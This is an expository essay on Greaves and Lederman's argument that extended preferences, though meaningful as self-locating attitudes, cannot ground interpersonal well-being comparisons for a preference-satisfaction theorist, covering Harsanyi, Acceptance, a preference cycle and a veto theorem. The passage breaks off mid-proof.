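# Greaves and Lederman on extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being

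## Comparing people's well-being by asking who one would rather be

An extended preference is a preference about whom to be, such as a preference for being Queen Victoria over being Spartacus. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have used such preferences to try to compare how well off different people are. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), Greaves and Lederman argue that extended preferences make sense, but that someone who equates well-being with the satisfaction of preferences cannot use them to ground comparisons between people.

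### The preference-satisfaction theory

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasurable experience. Objective-list theorists hold that several goods, such as understanding, accomplishment and close relationships, make a life better whether or not anyone wants them. On a third view, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants.

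Most defenders of the third view speak of preferences rather than desires, because counting satisfied desires gives the wrong answers. Suppose someone badly wants a good job and mildly wants a new bicycle. Getting either would satisfy one desire, but the job would do more for her. A preference relates a person to two alternatives, so it can reflect this difference. She prefers having the job without the bicycle to having the bicycle without the job.

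In its crudest form, the theory is that one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she actually prefers it, all things considered. Critics raise three standard objections, and defenders revise the theory to meet each one. First, some preferences have no bearing on the well-being of the person who holds them. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example of Derek Parfit's, in which Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never learns that the stranger did. The recovery does not make Parfit's life go better, so the theorist counts only self-regarding preferences. Second, a person may prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream, but what is better for her cannot form a cycle. The theorist therefore counts the preferences she would have if she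 were rational. Third, people make mistakes. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and prefers to leave home at 6 because he wrongly thinks he must, when 6.30 would do. Leaving at 6 is not better for him, so the theorist counts the preferences he would have with full information.

A person's idealised preferences are those that meet all these conditions. On the preference-satisfaction theory, one situation is better for a person than another exactly when her idealised preferences rank it higher.

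Greaves and Lederman exclude any condition of rationality that only a prior account of what is good for people could justify. If a theorist dismissed a preference for a life spent counting blades of grass as irrational because such a life is worthless, the life's worthlessness, rather than the person's preferences, would explain why it is bad for them. Her theory would then be an objective-list theory. Greaves and Lederman leave open whether idealisation may change someone's fundamental values, since preference-satisfaction theorists disagree about that.

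### Level comparisons and unit comparisons

Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons of well-being between people are true. A level comparison is a claim that one person in one situation is better off than another person in some situation. Their example is that each of them is actually better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. A unit comparison is a claim that one person's gain or loss is larger than another's. For example, if Donald gives five dollars to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, he loses far less than the child who receives a net can expect to gain.

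Large-scale policy analysis depends on comparing different people's well-being. A utilitarian has to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, and someone who judges policies by their effect on the worst off has to know who is worst off. Some economists tried to avoid both kinds of comparison by asking only whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. Greaves and Lederman point out that these economists were in effect assuming that an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one.

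A hedonist can ground comparisons between people in similarities between their brain states, and an objective-list theorist can look at their circumstances. A preference-satisfaction theorist starts with only a separate ranking of situations for each person. Suppose Emily prefers x to y and y to z, while Faruk prefers z to y and y to x. These rankings determine that Emily is better off in x than in y, but not whether Emily in x is better off than Faruk in x. They are consistent with Emily being better off than Faruk in every situation, and also with Faruk being better off than Emily in every situation.

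Unit comparisons require more than an order, even within one life, so theorists borrow from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences among lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. They showed that if someone's preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms, one can assign every outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has utility 0.7 for her. Exchanging a coconut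 for a strawberry then raises her utility by 0.7, and exchanging the strawberry for a banana raises it by a further 0.3.

The endpoints are arbitrary. Numbers from 0 to 100 would represent the same preferences equally well, and only the ratios between one person's gains stay fixed. Lotteries therefore do not help with comparisons between people. On scales from 0 to 1, a change might be worth 0.3 to Emily and 0.5 to Faruk. If we multiply all of Emily's numbers by ten, the same change is worth 3 to her. Neither person's preferences favour either scale.

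The step from utility to well-being is also disputed. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that utility rises in proportion to well-being, because a person's utilities may reflect her caution about risk as well as the size of her gains. For instance, if her utility were the square root of her well-being, she would refuse an even gamble between doubling her well-being and losing all of it, although the gamble would leave her expected well-being unchanged.

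### Harsanyi's observer

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to put different people's well-being on one scale. *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi 1953) is about moral judgements of how a society distributes income. Harsanyi proposed that such a judgement is impartial if the person making it is completely ignorant of their own position in society and has the same chance of occupying each. In a society of n people, this observer faces a lottery with a 1/n chance of being each of them, and so compares societies by ranking lotteries over being different people.

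William Vickrey had sketched a similar observer in 1945. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) traces how Vickrey's and Harsanyi's versions came to differ. The only thing Vickrey's observer does not know is who receives which income, and Harsanyi's two-page paper of 1953 did not clearly go further. In a footnote to the 1955 paper that contains his theorem on aggregating utilities, Harsanyi added that the observer must judge each position by the tastes and attitudes of the person who occupies it. From then on, imagining being Faruk meant imagining having his preferences as well as his income.

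This approach appeals to preference-satisfaction theorists because the observer ranks being Emily in x and being Faruk in y in a single ordering. If that ranking extends to lotteries, both can be placed on a single utility scale. Multiplying every number on the scale by ten increases Emily's gains and Faruk's by the same factor, so comparisons between them don't change. One observer's preferences would therefore supply a full set of interpersonal comparisons, though another observer's might supply a different set.

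Greaves and Lederman use Harsanyi's extended preferences but set aside the rest of his moral theory. They argue mostly about whether being one person in one situation ranks above being another person in another, with no chance involved. Level comparisons require only such a ranking. Lotteries matter only for unit comparisons, and the main argument does not depend on lotteries.

### Makena and Laurence

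Greaves and Lederman's running example has two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each will eat one or the other, so there are four possible worlds. An extended alternative is a pair (w, i), read as "being person i in world w", where the description of w includes everyone's preferences. Since one can consider being either person in each of the four worlds, the example has eight extended alternatives.

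| World | Makena eats | Laurence eats | Being Makena | Being Laurence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | meat | meat | (w₁, Makena) | (w₁, Laurence) |
| w₂ | meat | fish | (w₂, Makena) | (w₂, Laurence) |
| w₃ | fish | meat | (w₃, Makena) | (w₃, Laurence) |
| w₄ | fish | fish | (w₄, Makena) | (w₄, Laurence) |

Because Makena prefers meat, she ranks (w₂, Makena) above (w₄, Makena). This is an ordinary preference, since she is herself in both alternatives and only her dinner changes. If she also ranks (w₂, Makena) above (w₂, Laurence), she prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. This extended preference has the same form as a level comparison, with "is preferable to" in place of "is better off than".

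W is the set of worlds, N is the set of people, and X = W × N is the set of all extended alternatives. For extended alternatives a and b, a ⪰ᵢ b means that person i weakly prefers a to b (prefers a or is indifferent). Without the subscript, a ⪰ b means that the person in a is at least as well off as the person in b. This relation is the well-being ordering, the single ranking that the theorist hopes to derive from everyone's preferences.

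For simplicity, Greaves and Lederman assume that the sets are finite, that every person exists in every world, and that each person has the same extended preferences in all the worlds under consideration. They know of no good solution, on any version of the theory, to the problem of people whose fundamental preferences change during their lives, and the last assumption sets that problem aside. A referee suspected that the set-up was circular, since people have preferences over worlds whose descriptions already include those preferences. Greaves and Lederman answer that standard models of belief are built the same way. The description of each world in those models already includes what everyone believes, and the formal relation that represents belief only makes that part explicit.

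### What it is to prefer being someone else

People appear to have extended preferences as clearly as they have any others. "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is as good a sentence as "John would prefer to ride your bike than to ride his". John cannot act on the first preference, which is a problem for anyone who follows Adler in defining a preference as a ranking connected to choice. Greaves and Lederman instead mean the everyday attitude, which people can have even when they cannot act on it. In an example they borrow from Kenneth Arrow, a sick person would prefer to be well even when nothing can make them recover.

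It is harder to say what such a preference is about. Suppose Makena's preference is about a state of affairs in which Makena is Laurence and eats fish. That state of affairs is impossible, because Makena and Laurence are different people, and Makena knows this. Adler gives the example of Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980 who is asked to choose between the lives of Cleopatra and Shakespeare. If no one could have been born at a very different time, Sue Dean could not have ruled Egypt in the first century BC or written *Hamlet*. Asking her to imagine only the features of each life that she could have had may leave out features that affect how well the life goes, in which case her answer would not measure the well-being in it.

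Adler's own account replaces preferences with judgements when the comparison is between different people. If Sue Dean compares two possible lives of Cleopatra, she can ask which outcome she would prefer out of undivided sympathy for Cleopatra. She cannot do this when she compares Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about one person and, at the same time, only about another. In such cases, Adler takes her "extended preference" to be her judgement about which of the two is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this abandons the theorist's aim of grounding comparisons in preferences, since a judgement that Cleopatra is better off is a belief about the very comparison that needs grounding. The theorist also cannot rescue the proposal by claiming that preferences are themselves beliefs about what is better. On the preference-satisfaction theory, one thing is better for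 Bethan than another because she prefers it. If preferring it were believing it better, it would be better for her because she believed it was. The objection shows only that a preference-satisfaction theorist cannot adopt Adler's account, which could still be right as a theory of how people make comparisons.

Alex Voorhoeve, in a review of an earlier book by Adler, suggested a reading on which extended preferences are still preferences. An amnesiac who has forgotten who she is can sensibly hope to learn that she is Makena and about to eat meat, rather than Laurence and about to eat fish. On this reading, Makena's extended preference is the preference she would have between those two pieces of news behind such a veil of ignorance. Voorhoeve himself worried that the amnesiac might be able to tell from her own preferences that she could not be Laurence. She must keep some preferences in order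 to hope for anything, and being the same person over time may require great psychological similarity. Greaves and Lederman find so strict a requirement on personal identity implausible, and they add that someone can have preferences without knowing what they are. They accept that the amnesiac's hopes would roughly match Makena's extended preferences, but they object that the veil is unnecessary and does little to explain what those preferences are.

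Adler has a different objection to the veil, which is more damaging to this theory. The preferences that bear on well-being are supposed to be informed, but amnesia behind the veil would deprive people of relevant knowledge, such as whether their tastes came from parental indoctrination or from adapting to hardship.

### Self-locating preferences and centred worlds

The answer Greaves and Lederman favour starts from a puzzle about belief. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped and fixed the sack because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess would not explain what he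 did unless he also believed that he was John Perry, which he would again express using "I".

Lewis (1979) gives a purer case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so they must lack some other kind of knowledge. Lewis concludes that to believe something is, in general, to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Philosophers call attitudes of this sort self-locating, or *de se*. Lewis also describes a madman named Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume, because his delusion is about which person he himself is.

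Greaves and Lederman's central argument is that if Heimson can believe that he is Hume without believing the impossible proposition that Heimson is Hume, he can also prefer being Hume without preferring that this proposition be true. Everyone needs some account of what Perry came to believe in the supermarket, and the right account, whatever it is, should extend to Makena's preference about being Laurence. Extended preferences are preferences for the same reason that self-locating beliefs are beliefs, so we don't need to reinterpret them as judgements.

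To make the idea precise, they use centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with an individual in it, the centre. The content of Heimson's belief that he himself was born in Edinburgh is the set of centred worlds whose centre was born there, whereas the content of the belief that Hume was born in Edinburgh is the set of centred worlds in which Hume was born there, whoever the centre is. The pairs in the restaurant table are centred worlds, and a person's preferences are a ranking of them. The pair (w₂, Laurence) is a world in which two people eat dinner, considered from Laurence's place, and nothing impossible happens in it. Makena's preference seemed to involve something impossible because we were trying to state it as a preference about worlds alone.

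A person can prefer to be someone else while knowing who she is. Makena can prefer being Laurence in some situation while knowing that she is Makena, just as she can prefer to be cured while knowing that she will stay ill. Beliefs are different. She cannot coherently believe that she will be cured while knowing that she will stay ill, and Heimson can believe that he is Hume only because he is confused. Harsanyi's observer had to be ignorant of her identity for a different reason, to keep self-interest out of a moral judgement.

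Adler had considered a self-locating reading and rejected it. He argues that someone who knows she is Sue Dean can treat "I am Cleopatra" only as a fiction, and that people like different things in fiction than in life. Sue Dean might prefer the story of an addict who resolves to recover and dies in the street to the story of a contented accountant, because the addict's story has more drama. She may indeed judge the lives as stories, but knowing that an alternative is not actual does not make it a story. A sick person can prefer to be well without treating health as fiction. Sue Dean's taste for drama is a reason to check that she is answering the question of which life she would rather lead, but it does not show that the question has no content.

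Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that Lewis's account misdescribes many desires, because people rank outcomes in which they do not exist, and someone who does not exist in an outcome has no properties there. The restaurant model avoids such cases by assuming that everyone exists in every world. Greaves and Lederman are not firmly committed to the model. One of them doubts that centred worlds are the best way to treat cases like Perry's, and one would rather replace the pairs with very detailed descriptions of a life, so that merely being Makena rather than someone with an otherwise identical life could not affect well-being. They hold that none of their later arguments depends on the choice.

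Extended preferences need the same corrections as other preferences. Adler imagines a spectator who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment and would therefore rather be a wrongdoer in prison than one who escaped. If this preference counted, the prisoner would count as better off than the fugitive. Greaves and Lederman include only the extended preferences a person would have if she were self-interested, rational and fully informed, and the theorist must build the well-being ordering from these.

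## Why the theory needs agreement about each person's life, and why agreement fails

Harsanyi and Arrow thought that rational, well-informed people would all rank extended alternatives the same way, so that everyone has the same idealised extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman call this the Principle of Full Coincidence. If it were true, the well-being ordering would be the ranking that everyone shares.

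People's actual extended preferences seem to differ. One person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure than a life of quiet contemplation and a taste for contemplation, while another would prefer the quiet life. In a 1977 book, Harsanyi argued that such disagreements disappear once we describe the alternatives fully enough. He held that psychological laws determine a person's preferences, given her genes and history. If two people seem to disagree about the adventurous life, he thought, our description of it has left out what causes a taste for adventure.

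### Causes and objects of preference

In *Extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman reply with an example borrowed from Broome (1998). Olga, an academic, values intellectual achievement above high earnings, and Neil, a banker, has the opposite preference, each as a result of various causes. Each compares two packages. One combines an academic career with an academic's tastes and the causes of those tastes, and the other combines the banker's equivalents. Olga still prefers the academic package, because she does not much value having a high salary, even in combination with valuing a high salary. Neil still prefers the banker's package. Olga's upbringing gave her this extended preference as well as her ordinary ones, and including an upbringing in each package does not undo the effect of her own.

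The general mistake is the subject of Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Suppose your preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on your age (t), and that this utility function represents them:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

The older you are, the more weight you give to comfort. If you have more comfort than excitement, U also rises as t rises, but this does not mean that you like getting older. If we divide the function by t/100, we get another one:

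V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

At every age, V represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement as U does. But V falls as t rises if e is greater than 1. Your age explains your preferences here, but neither function contains information about what age you would prefer to be.

Harsanyi's argument has the same problem on a larger scale. If psychological laws determine preferences, a single formula could derive anyone's extended preferences from her complete causal history, but it would give a different ranking for each history. We might try to get one ranking by scoring each life according to the tastes that the causes in that life would produce, using Olga's tastes for Olga's life and Neil's for Neil's. The two scores would come from different utility functions, so comparing them would be as arbitrary as comparing Emily's numbers with Faruk's. Broome points out that everyone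 might prefer the life with the lower score.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm stated the idea behind Harsanyi's argument most openly. He proposed taking whatever makes two people's preferences differ and treating it as one of the things they have preferences about, so that it would no longer shape those preferences. Broome calls this a fantasy. An academic who considers a life without academic values still uses those values to evaluate it.

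Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the causal one. If I took on all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so living as Neil would be exactly as good for me as it is for Neil. The same is true for everyone. So if what is better for each of us is what each of us prefers, we must all rank being Neil and being Olga the same way. Broome accepts everything except this last step. If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, the step implies that Neil is better off than Olga because I would rather be Neil, but my preference couldn't make him better off. If preferences merely tend to follow what is good for people, the argument applies only to rational and well-informed preferences, and Broome sees no reason why even those should agree. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser because he values adding to knowledge, whereas a financial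 adviser might value an opulent lifestyle. He doubts that either of them is irrational or misinformed, or that an objective scale ranks the two lives.

The theorist counts only idealised preferences, so whether people agree depends on what the idealisation involves. Olga could learn every fact about banking and remove every cycle from her preferences without coming to value a high salary. The theorist has already ruled out any standard of rationality on which her values or Neil's would be irrational. Greaves and Lederman conclude that Full Coincidence is false of idealised preferences too. Harsanyi may have found Full Coincidence plausible because he sometimes wrote as though well-being were a felt satisfaction. On that view, each life contains some quantity of satisfaction, and we could expect well-informed people to agree about which life contains more. A preference-satisfaction theorist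 cannot appeal to any such quantity.

### Two commitments

If people's extended preferences differ, the theorist needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one ranking. Such a rule is hard to find, as Greaves and Lederman explain in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016). But in their main argument, they grant that a reasonable rule exists and require only that it meet two conditions.

The first is Ordinary Preference Satisfaction. For any person i and any worlds x and y, (x, i) ⪰ᵢ (y, i) if and only if (x, i) ⪰ (y, i). The well-being ordering ranks two situations of one person exactly as that person does. For example, Makena is better off eating meat than fish if and only if she prefers meat to fish. The theorist cannot give up this condition, because it is the preference-satisfaction theory itself, stated for extended alternatives.

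The second condition, Strict Unanimity, concerns strict preference, which excludes indifference. We write a ≻ₖ b when person k strictly prefers a to b, and a ≻ b when the person in a is better off than the person in b. The condition is that if a ≻ₖ b for every person k, then a ≻ b. Greaves and Lederman admit that a theory could violate this condition and still derive well-being from preferences. For example, a perverse rule might rank a below b whenever everyone preferred a. But if satisfying preferences is good for people, as the theory assumes, then a preference that everyone shares must count for something.

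### The cycle

Take two people, i and j, and two worlds, w and z, and suppose that four things are true:

- i prefers w to z for herself: (w, i) ≻ᵢ (z, i).
- j prefers w to z for himself: (w, j) ≻ⱼ (z, j).
- Everyone prefers being i in z to being j in w: (z, i) ≻ₖ (w, j) for every k.
- Everyone prefers being j in z to being i in w: (z, j) ≻ₖ (w, i) for every k.

By Ordinary Preference Satisfaction, i and j are each better off in w than in z. By Strict Unanimity, i in z is better off than j in w, and j in z is better off than i in w. Together these give:

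(w, i) ≻ (z, i) ≻ (w, j) ≻ (z, j) ≻ (w, i)

The chain begins and ends with i in w, so if "better off than" is transitive, i is better off in w than she is in w, which is absurd.

Neither person's own preferences contain a cycle. The four suppositions give them these rankings:

| | Person i | Person j |
|---|---|---|
| Best | (z, j) | (z, i) |
| Second | (w, i) | (w, j) |
| Third | (z, i) | (z, j) |
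| Worst | (w, j) | (w, i) |

Anyone else in the population could share either ranking. The case is unusual because i and j disagree about each other's lives. Person j would rather be himself in w than in z, but i would much rather be j in z than j in w. Person j disagrees with i about i's life in the same way.

Greaves and Lederman see little promise in denying that everyone could agree on the two comparisons between i and j. People's extended preferences do not always coincide, but that is no reason to think they never do, and an aggregation rule should at least be able to handle agreement. Even if millions of people would never be unanimous about such things, a theory of what well-being is should also hold for small populations, and i and j alone are enough to produce the cycle.

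The more promising response is to deny that rational people could disagree about one person's life in this way. According to the Principle of Acceptance, if (w, i) ⪰ᵢ (z, i), then (w, i) ⪰ⱼ (z, i) for every rational person j. So if Makena prefers eating meat, Laurence must rank being Makena and eating meat at least as high as being Makena and eating fish, even though he would order fish for himself. Acceptance follows from Full Coincidence but is much weaker, because it lets Laurence rank being Makena and eating meat above or below being Laurence and eating fish.

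The principle blocks the cycle by constraining person i's view of j's life. Since j prefers w to z, i must rank (w, j) at least as high as (z, j). But i already ranks (z, j) above (w, i), (w, i) above (z, i), and (z, i) above (w, j). Adding the required ranking would make i's preferences circular, so no rational person could have them. Sen used a stronger version of the principle, on which others must rank a person's situations exactly as she does, so they may not be indifferent where she has a strict preference. The weaker version is enough here, and objections to it apply equally to Sen's.

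Economists who study how to combine people's opinions about welfare call such disagreements the problem of paternalism. In *Extensive social choice and the problem of paternalism*, Kamaga (2006) says that Sen, Kevin Roberts and Kotaro Suzumura avoided the problem by assuming that paternalistic opinions never occur. Kamaga allows for such opinions and looks for rules that give priority to the person concerned. The simplest such rule ranks societies by adding up each person's welfare as she herself assesses it. A preference-satisfaction theorist could not replace Acceptance with this priority, because it would not remove the cycle. Ordinary Preference Satisfaction already requires letting i decide about i's life and j about j's. The theorist would still have to overrule at least one of the two unanimous comparisons, and because the case is symmetrical, it gives no reason to overrule one rather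 than the other.

### Arguments for Acceptance

The theorist needs Acceptance, but that is no evidence that it is true, and Greaves and Lederman think its defenders have tended to confuse the two. Harsanyi described Acceptance as merely the familiar principle of consumers' sovereignty, on which a person's own preferences define her interests. But that principle amounts to Ordinary Preference Satisfaction, a claim about what is good for a person, which implies nothing about what other people prefer. Sen wrote that one could justify Acceptance on ethical grounds, as part of the exercise of extended sympathy, and the same reply applies.

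Harsanyi may instead have meant that we should not impose our tastes on others. Suppose Petra likes meat, and Quinn accepts that she should choose her own dinner. He can still prefer being Petra, with her tastes, and eating fish to being Petra, with the same tastes, and eating meat. He does not want to interfere with her choice, so his preference is compatible with the principle.

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik offered a different argument in 1968. He wrote that person 2 can experience the alternative of being person 1 only by transforming himself in imagination into person 1, so the alternative must have the same utility for both. In this setting, utility only represents preferences, so the imagined transformation can only mean that person 2 uses empathy to understand accurately what person 1's life is like. Greaves and Lederman agree that he must do this for his preference to be well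 informed. But two people can imagine the same life equally well and still differ about whether they would want it.

The step can look obvious, perhaps because Harsanyi, in a passage that Adler quotes, has us ask what we would prefer if we had the other person's tastes. If Quinn had Petra's tastes, he would prefer what Petra prefers. But his extended preferences are the ones he has now, before any such change. The exercise also couldn't rank Petra's life against Laurence's, because Quinn might give one answer with Petra's tastes and a different one with Laurence's. Greaves and Lederman find one valid argument for Acceptance, but it assumes a link between rational preference and betterness that they think creates other problems.

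### The case against Acceptance

Olga can also compare two lives in which she has a banker's tastes, one as an academic and one as a banker. Neil, who has those tastes, prefers to be a banker, but Olga might prefer to be an academic. She may have so little regard for a banker's preferences that she wants them to go unsatisfied even if she comes to have them. Acceptance implies that no rational person could have this preference, but it seems to follow naturally from what Olga values. As Greaves and Lederman note, she can still treat the frustration of her preferences as bad by preferring an academic life with an academic's tastes to an academic life with a banker's tastes.

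Olga's extended preference rests on the same high regard for intellectual achievement as her ordinary preference for an academic career, which the theorist counts as showing what is good for her. To exclude the extended preference on the grounds that it expresses an ideal about how people should live, and so is not self-interested, the theorist would need a reason to treat the two differently that did not simply assume Acceptance. The theorist could also let idealisation change people's fundamental values, but full information and consistency, as defined so far in the theory, give Olga no reason to change hers.

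Greaves and Lederman's argument is a trilemma. On the first horn, idealisation involves only these modest conditions, so Acceptance is false, nothing prevents the cycle, and the theorist has to give up Ordinary Preference Satisfaction or Strict Unanimity. They think the project would then have failed, because the resulting theory would no longer be a preference-satisfaction theory in letter or in spirit.

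### Do Olga and Neil produce the cycle?

As Greaves and Lederman tell the story, Olga and Neil do not have the same pattern of preferences as i and j, although Greaves and Lederman say they have exactly that pattern. Let w be the world in which Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker, and let z be the world in which they have swapped careers. Each prefers w for himself or herself, and we can suppose that each would rather be the other in z, as the pattern requires. But the cycle also requires everyone to prefer being Neil in z, an academic with a banker's tastes, to being Olga in w, an academic with an academic's tastes, and Olga has said that she prefers the second. The other unanimous comparison requires Neil to prefer being a banker with an academic's tastes to being a banker who likes banking, which is no easier to find in the story.

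A fuller example has to make z attractive in some further way, so suppose that both of them are much healthier in z. Suppose also that points can represent each person's extended preferences: 10 for having their favoured career, 1 for having their favoured tastes, 2 if career and tastes match, and 5 for the better health in z. The points describe each person's own ranking, and we cannot compare Olga's points with Neil's.

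| Extended alternative | Career | Tastes | Health | Olga's points | Neil's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w, Olga) | academic | academic's | worse | 13 | 2 |
| (w, Neil) | banker | banker's | worse | 2 | 13 |
| (z, Olga) | banker | academic's | better | 6 | 15 |
| (z, Neil) | academic | banker's | better | 15 | 6 |

These two rankings generate the cycle, with Olga as i and Neil as j. Each would rather keep their favourite career than gain the extra health. Both would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w, and both would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w. They can easily agree on these comparisons because the two lives in each have the same career, so their disagreement about careers makes no difference. Anyone will agree if they care more about the extra health than about whether they have an academic's or a banker's tastes and whether those tastes suit the career. Olga can still prefer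 an academic's tastes to a banker's in an academic life, as long as her health is the same in both.

The argument therefore survives, although it depends on a more detailed case than the one in the paper. Greaves and Lederman warn in a footnote that they assume their informal examples could be filled in to fit the formal model. The fuller case also requires less of Olga's preferences than the original. If a match between career and tastes were worth 12 points and the extra health 15, she would want a banker's tastes satisfied whenever health was equal, and the four alternatives would still come out in the same order for both of them. So a theorist cannot avoid the cycle just by insisting that no rational person would want her own tastes, whatever they turned out to be, to go unsatisfied for the sake of a career.

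## When rational preferences still disagree, and when they must agree

A theorist could defend the Principle of Acceptance by expecting more of idealised people. So far, full information has meant knowing things like train times, and rationality has meant little more than avoiding cyclic preferences. But if there are facts about how well off people are, a fully informed person would know those too. Greaves and Lederman suppose that she would know everyone's idealised preferences and how well-being depends on them, so she could work out the well-being ordering. It also seems irrational to believe that one life is at least as good as another for the person living it but not weakly prefer it.

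This reasoning does not bring back an objective list of goods. It requires only that a person's preferences fit her own beliefs about well-being, and on this theory facts about preferences make those beliefs true. The result is the weak preferences-betterness principle. For all extended alternatives a and b, and every idealised person i:

If a ⪰ b, then a ⪰ᵢ b.

Acceptance follows in two steps. Suppose Makena weakly prefers eating meat to eating fish. By Ordinary Preference Satisfaction, she is at least as well off eating meat as eating fish. By the weak principle, every idealised person, including Laurence, then weakly prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Makena and eating fish. The same reasoning works for any person and any two of their situations, so rational people could not have the preferences that produced the cycle.

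People can still disagree under the weak principle because it allows any preference between incomparable alternatives. Two alternatives are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The value of the rescue therefore depends on how much disagreement about different people's lives remains.

### One dissenter is enough

If one idealised person strictly prefers a to b and another strictly prefers b to a, the two alternatives are incomparable. If they were comparable, one would be at least as good as the other. If that were a, then by the weak principle every idealised person would weakly prefer a to b, so none of them would strictly prefer b. The same argument applies if b is at least as good as a.

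If Olga and Neil are both rational, then the academic's life and the banker's life are incomparable. Greaves and Lederman do not find that result troubling in itself, but the same thing happens in almost all comparisons. Suppose one citizen's idealised preferences treat education as making a life worse, while everyone else's treat it as making a life better. Take two people whose lives are alike except that one is better educated. Because of the one citizen, the better-educated person does not count as at least as well off as the other. Because of everyone else, the less-educated person doesn't either, so the two are incomparable. Greaves and Lederman expect the same for wealth, pleasure, achievement and health. In a country of even medium size, some pair of citizens will have opposite strict preferences about almost any two people's lives.

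Comparisons within a single life survive, because Acceptance requires everyone to agree with the person whose life it is. But the theorist had those comparisons before she introduced extended preferences. This is the second horn of the trilemma, where the theory respects each person's preferences about her own life but delivers almost no comparisons between people.

### Would partial comparisons be enough?

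A defender might reply that comparisons of well-being are rough anyway. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them with an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any account of well-being. If their circumstances are similar, there may be no answer to who is better off. Pivato points out that rough comparisons are enough to settle many policy questions, such as whether to move wealth from the fabulously rich to the destitute or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

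Pivato's ordering must rank each person's possible physical circumstances as she ranks them herself, much as Ordinary Preference Satisfaction requires. It must also allow a minimum of comparability between people: however well or badly off Olga is, some circumstances would make Neil at least as well off as she is, and others would make him no better off.

On the second horn, this minimum survives unless somebody would rather be Olga as she is than be Neil in any circumstances, or would rather be Neil in any circumstances than be Olga as she is. Suppose that each citizen weakly prefers some situation of Neil's to Olga's present situation. Of all these situations, take the one that Neil himself likes best. By Acceptance, each citizen ranks it at least as high as the one she weakly preferred to Olga's. Everyone therefore weakly prefers it to Olga's present situation, and the theorist can say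 that Neil would be at least as well off in it as Olga is now. By a parallel argument, there is also a situation in which he would be no better off than she is.

So the second horn need not eliminate every comparison, but whether any particular one survives depends on the most extreme citizen. Someone who despised Zara's values enough might rather be Juan in the camp, and the modest conditions of rationality don't exclude that preference. One of Pivato's constructions uses a jury and counts only comparisons on which all the jurors agree, but he has more options because he treats the ordering as objective fact, about which individuals can be mistaken. A preference-satisfaction theorist holds that preferences determine the facts about well-being, so she cannot dismiss a rational juror as mistaken about them. She cannot settle for a two-thirds majority either, since, as Pivato notes, that could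 produce cycles.

### Dropping the weak principle

The proof of incomparability used the weak principle, so the theorist might drop it and let rational people's preferences depart from the well-being ordering. She would then need an aggregation rule. In their companion paper, Greaves and Lederman begin with the Strong Pareto Rule, which Adler proposed in a 2012 book:

a ⪰ b if and only if a ⪰ᵢ b for every person i.

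This leads back to the second horn, because the citizen who thinks education is harmful still blocks the comparison. No ordering that satisfies the weak principle could contain more "at least as good as" comparisons than this rule provides. The rule provides even fewer if the theorist counts every preference that someone could rationally have, as Adler sometimes suggested. Reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking, so if rationality requires only consistency, someone could rationally hold the opposite of any strict preference, and the rule implies that nobody is better off than anybody else.

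The obvious remedy is a rule that gives no single person a veto. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how hard it is to find good rules for combining rankings, but Arrow required the combined ranking to be complete, and a well-being ordering may have some gaps. Greaves and Lederman's Spinelessness Theorem does without completeness. It concerns any rule that meets these conditions:

- **Reflexivity:** every alternative is at least as good as itself.
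- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers a to b, then a is better than b. (This is Strict Unanimity under its usual name.)
- **Transitive betterness:** if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how a compares with b depends only on how each person ranks a against b.
- **Sufficient diversity:** within some large set of alternatives, people could rationally rank any four in any combination of ways.
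- **Anonymity:** the rule treats people alike. It may give Annie's preferences extra weight on questions about her own life, but only if it does the same for Ben's on questions about his.

Under any such rule, everyone has a veto over every pair in the large set. If even one person strictly prefers b to a, then a is not better than b.

To prove this, call a group decisive if one alternative is better than another whenever all the group's members strictly prefer it.

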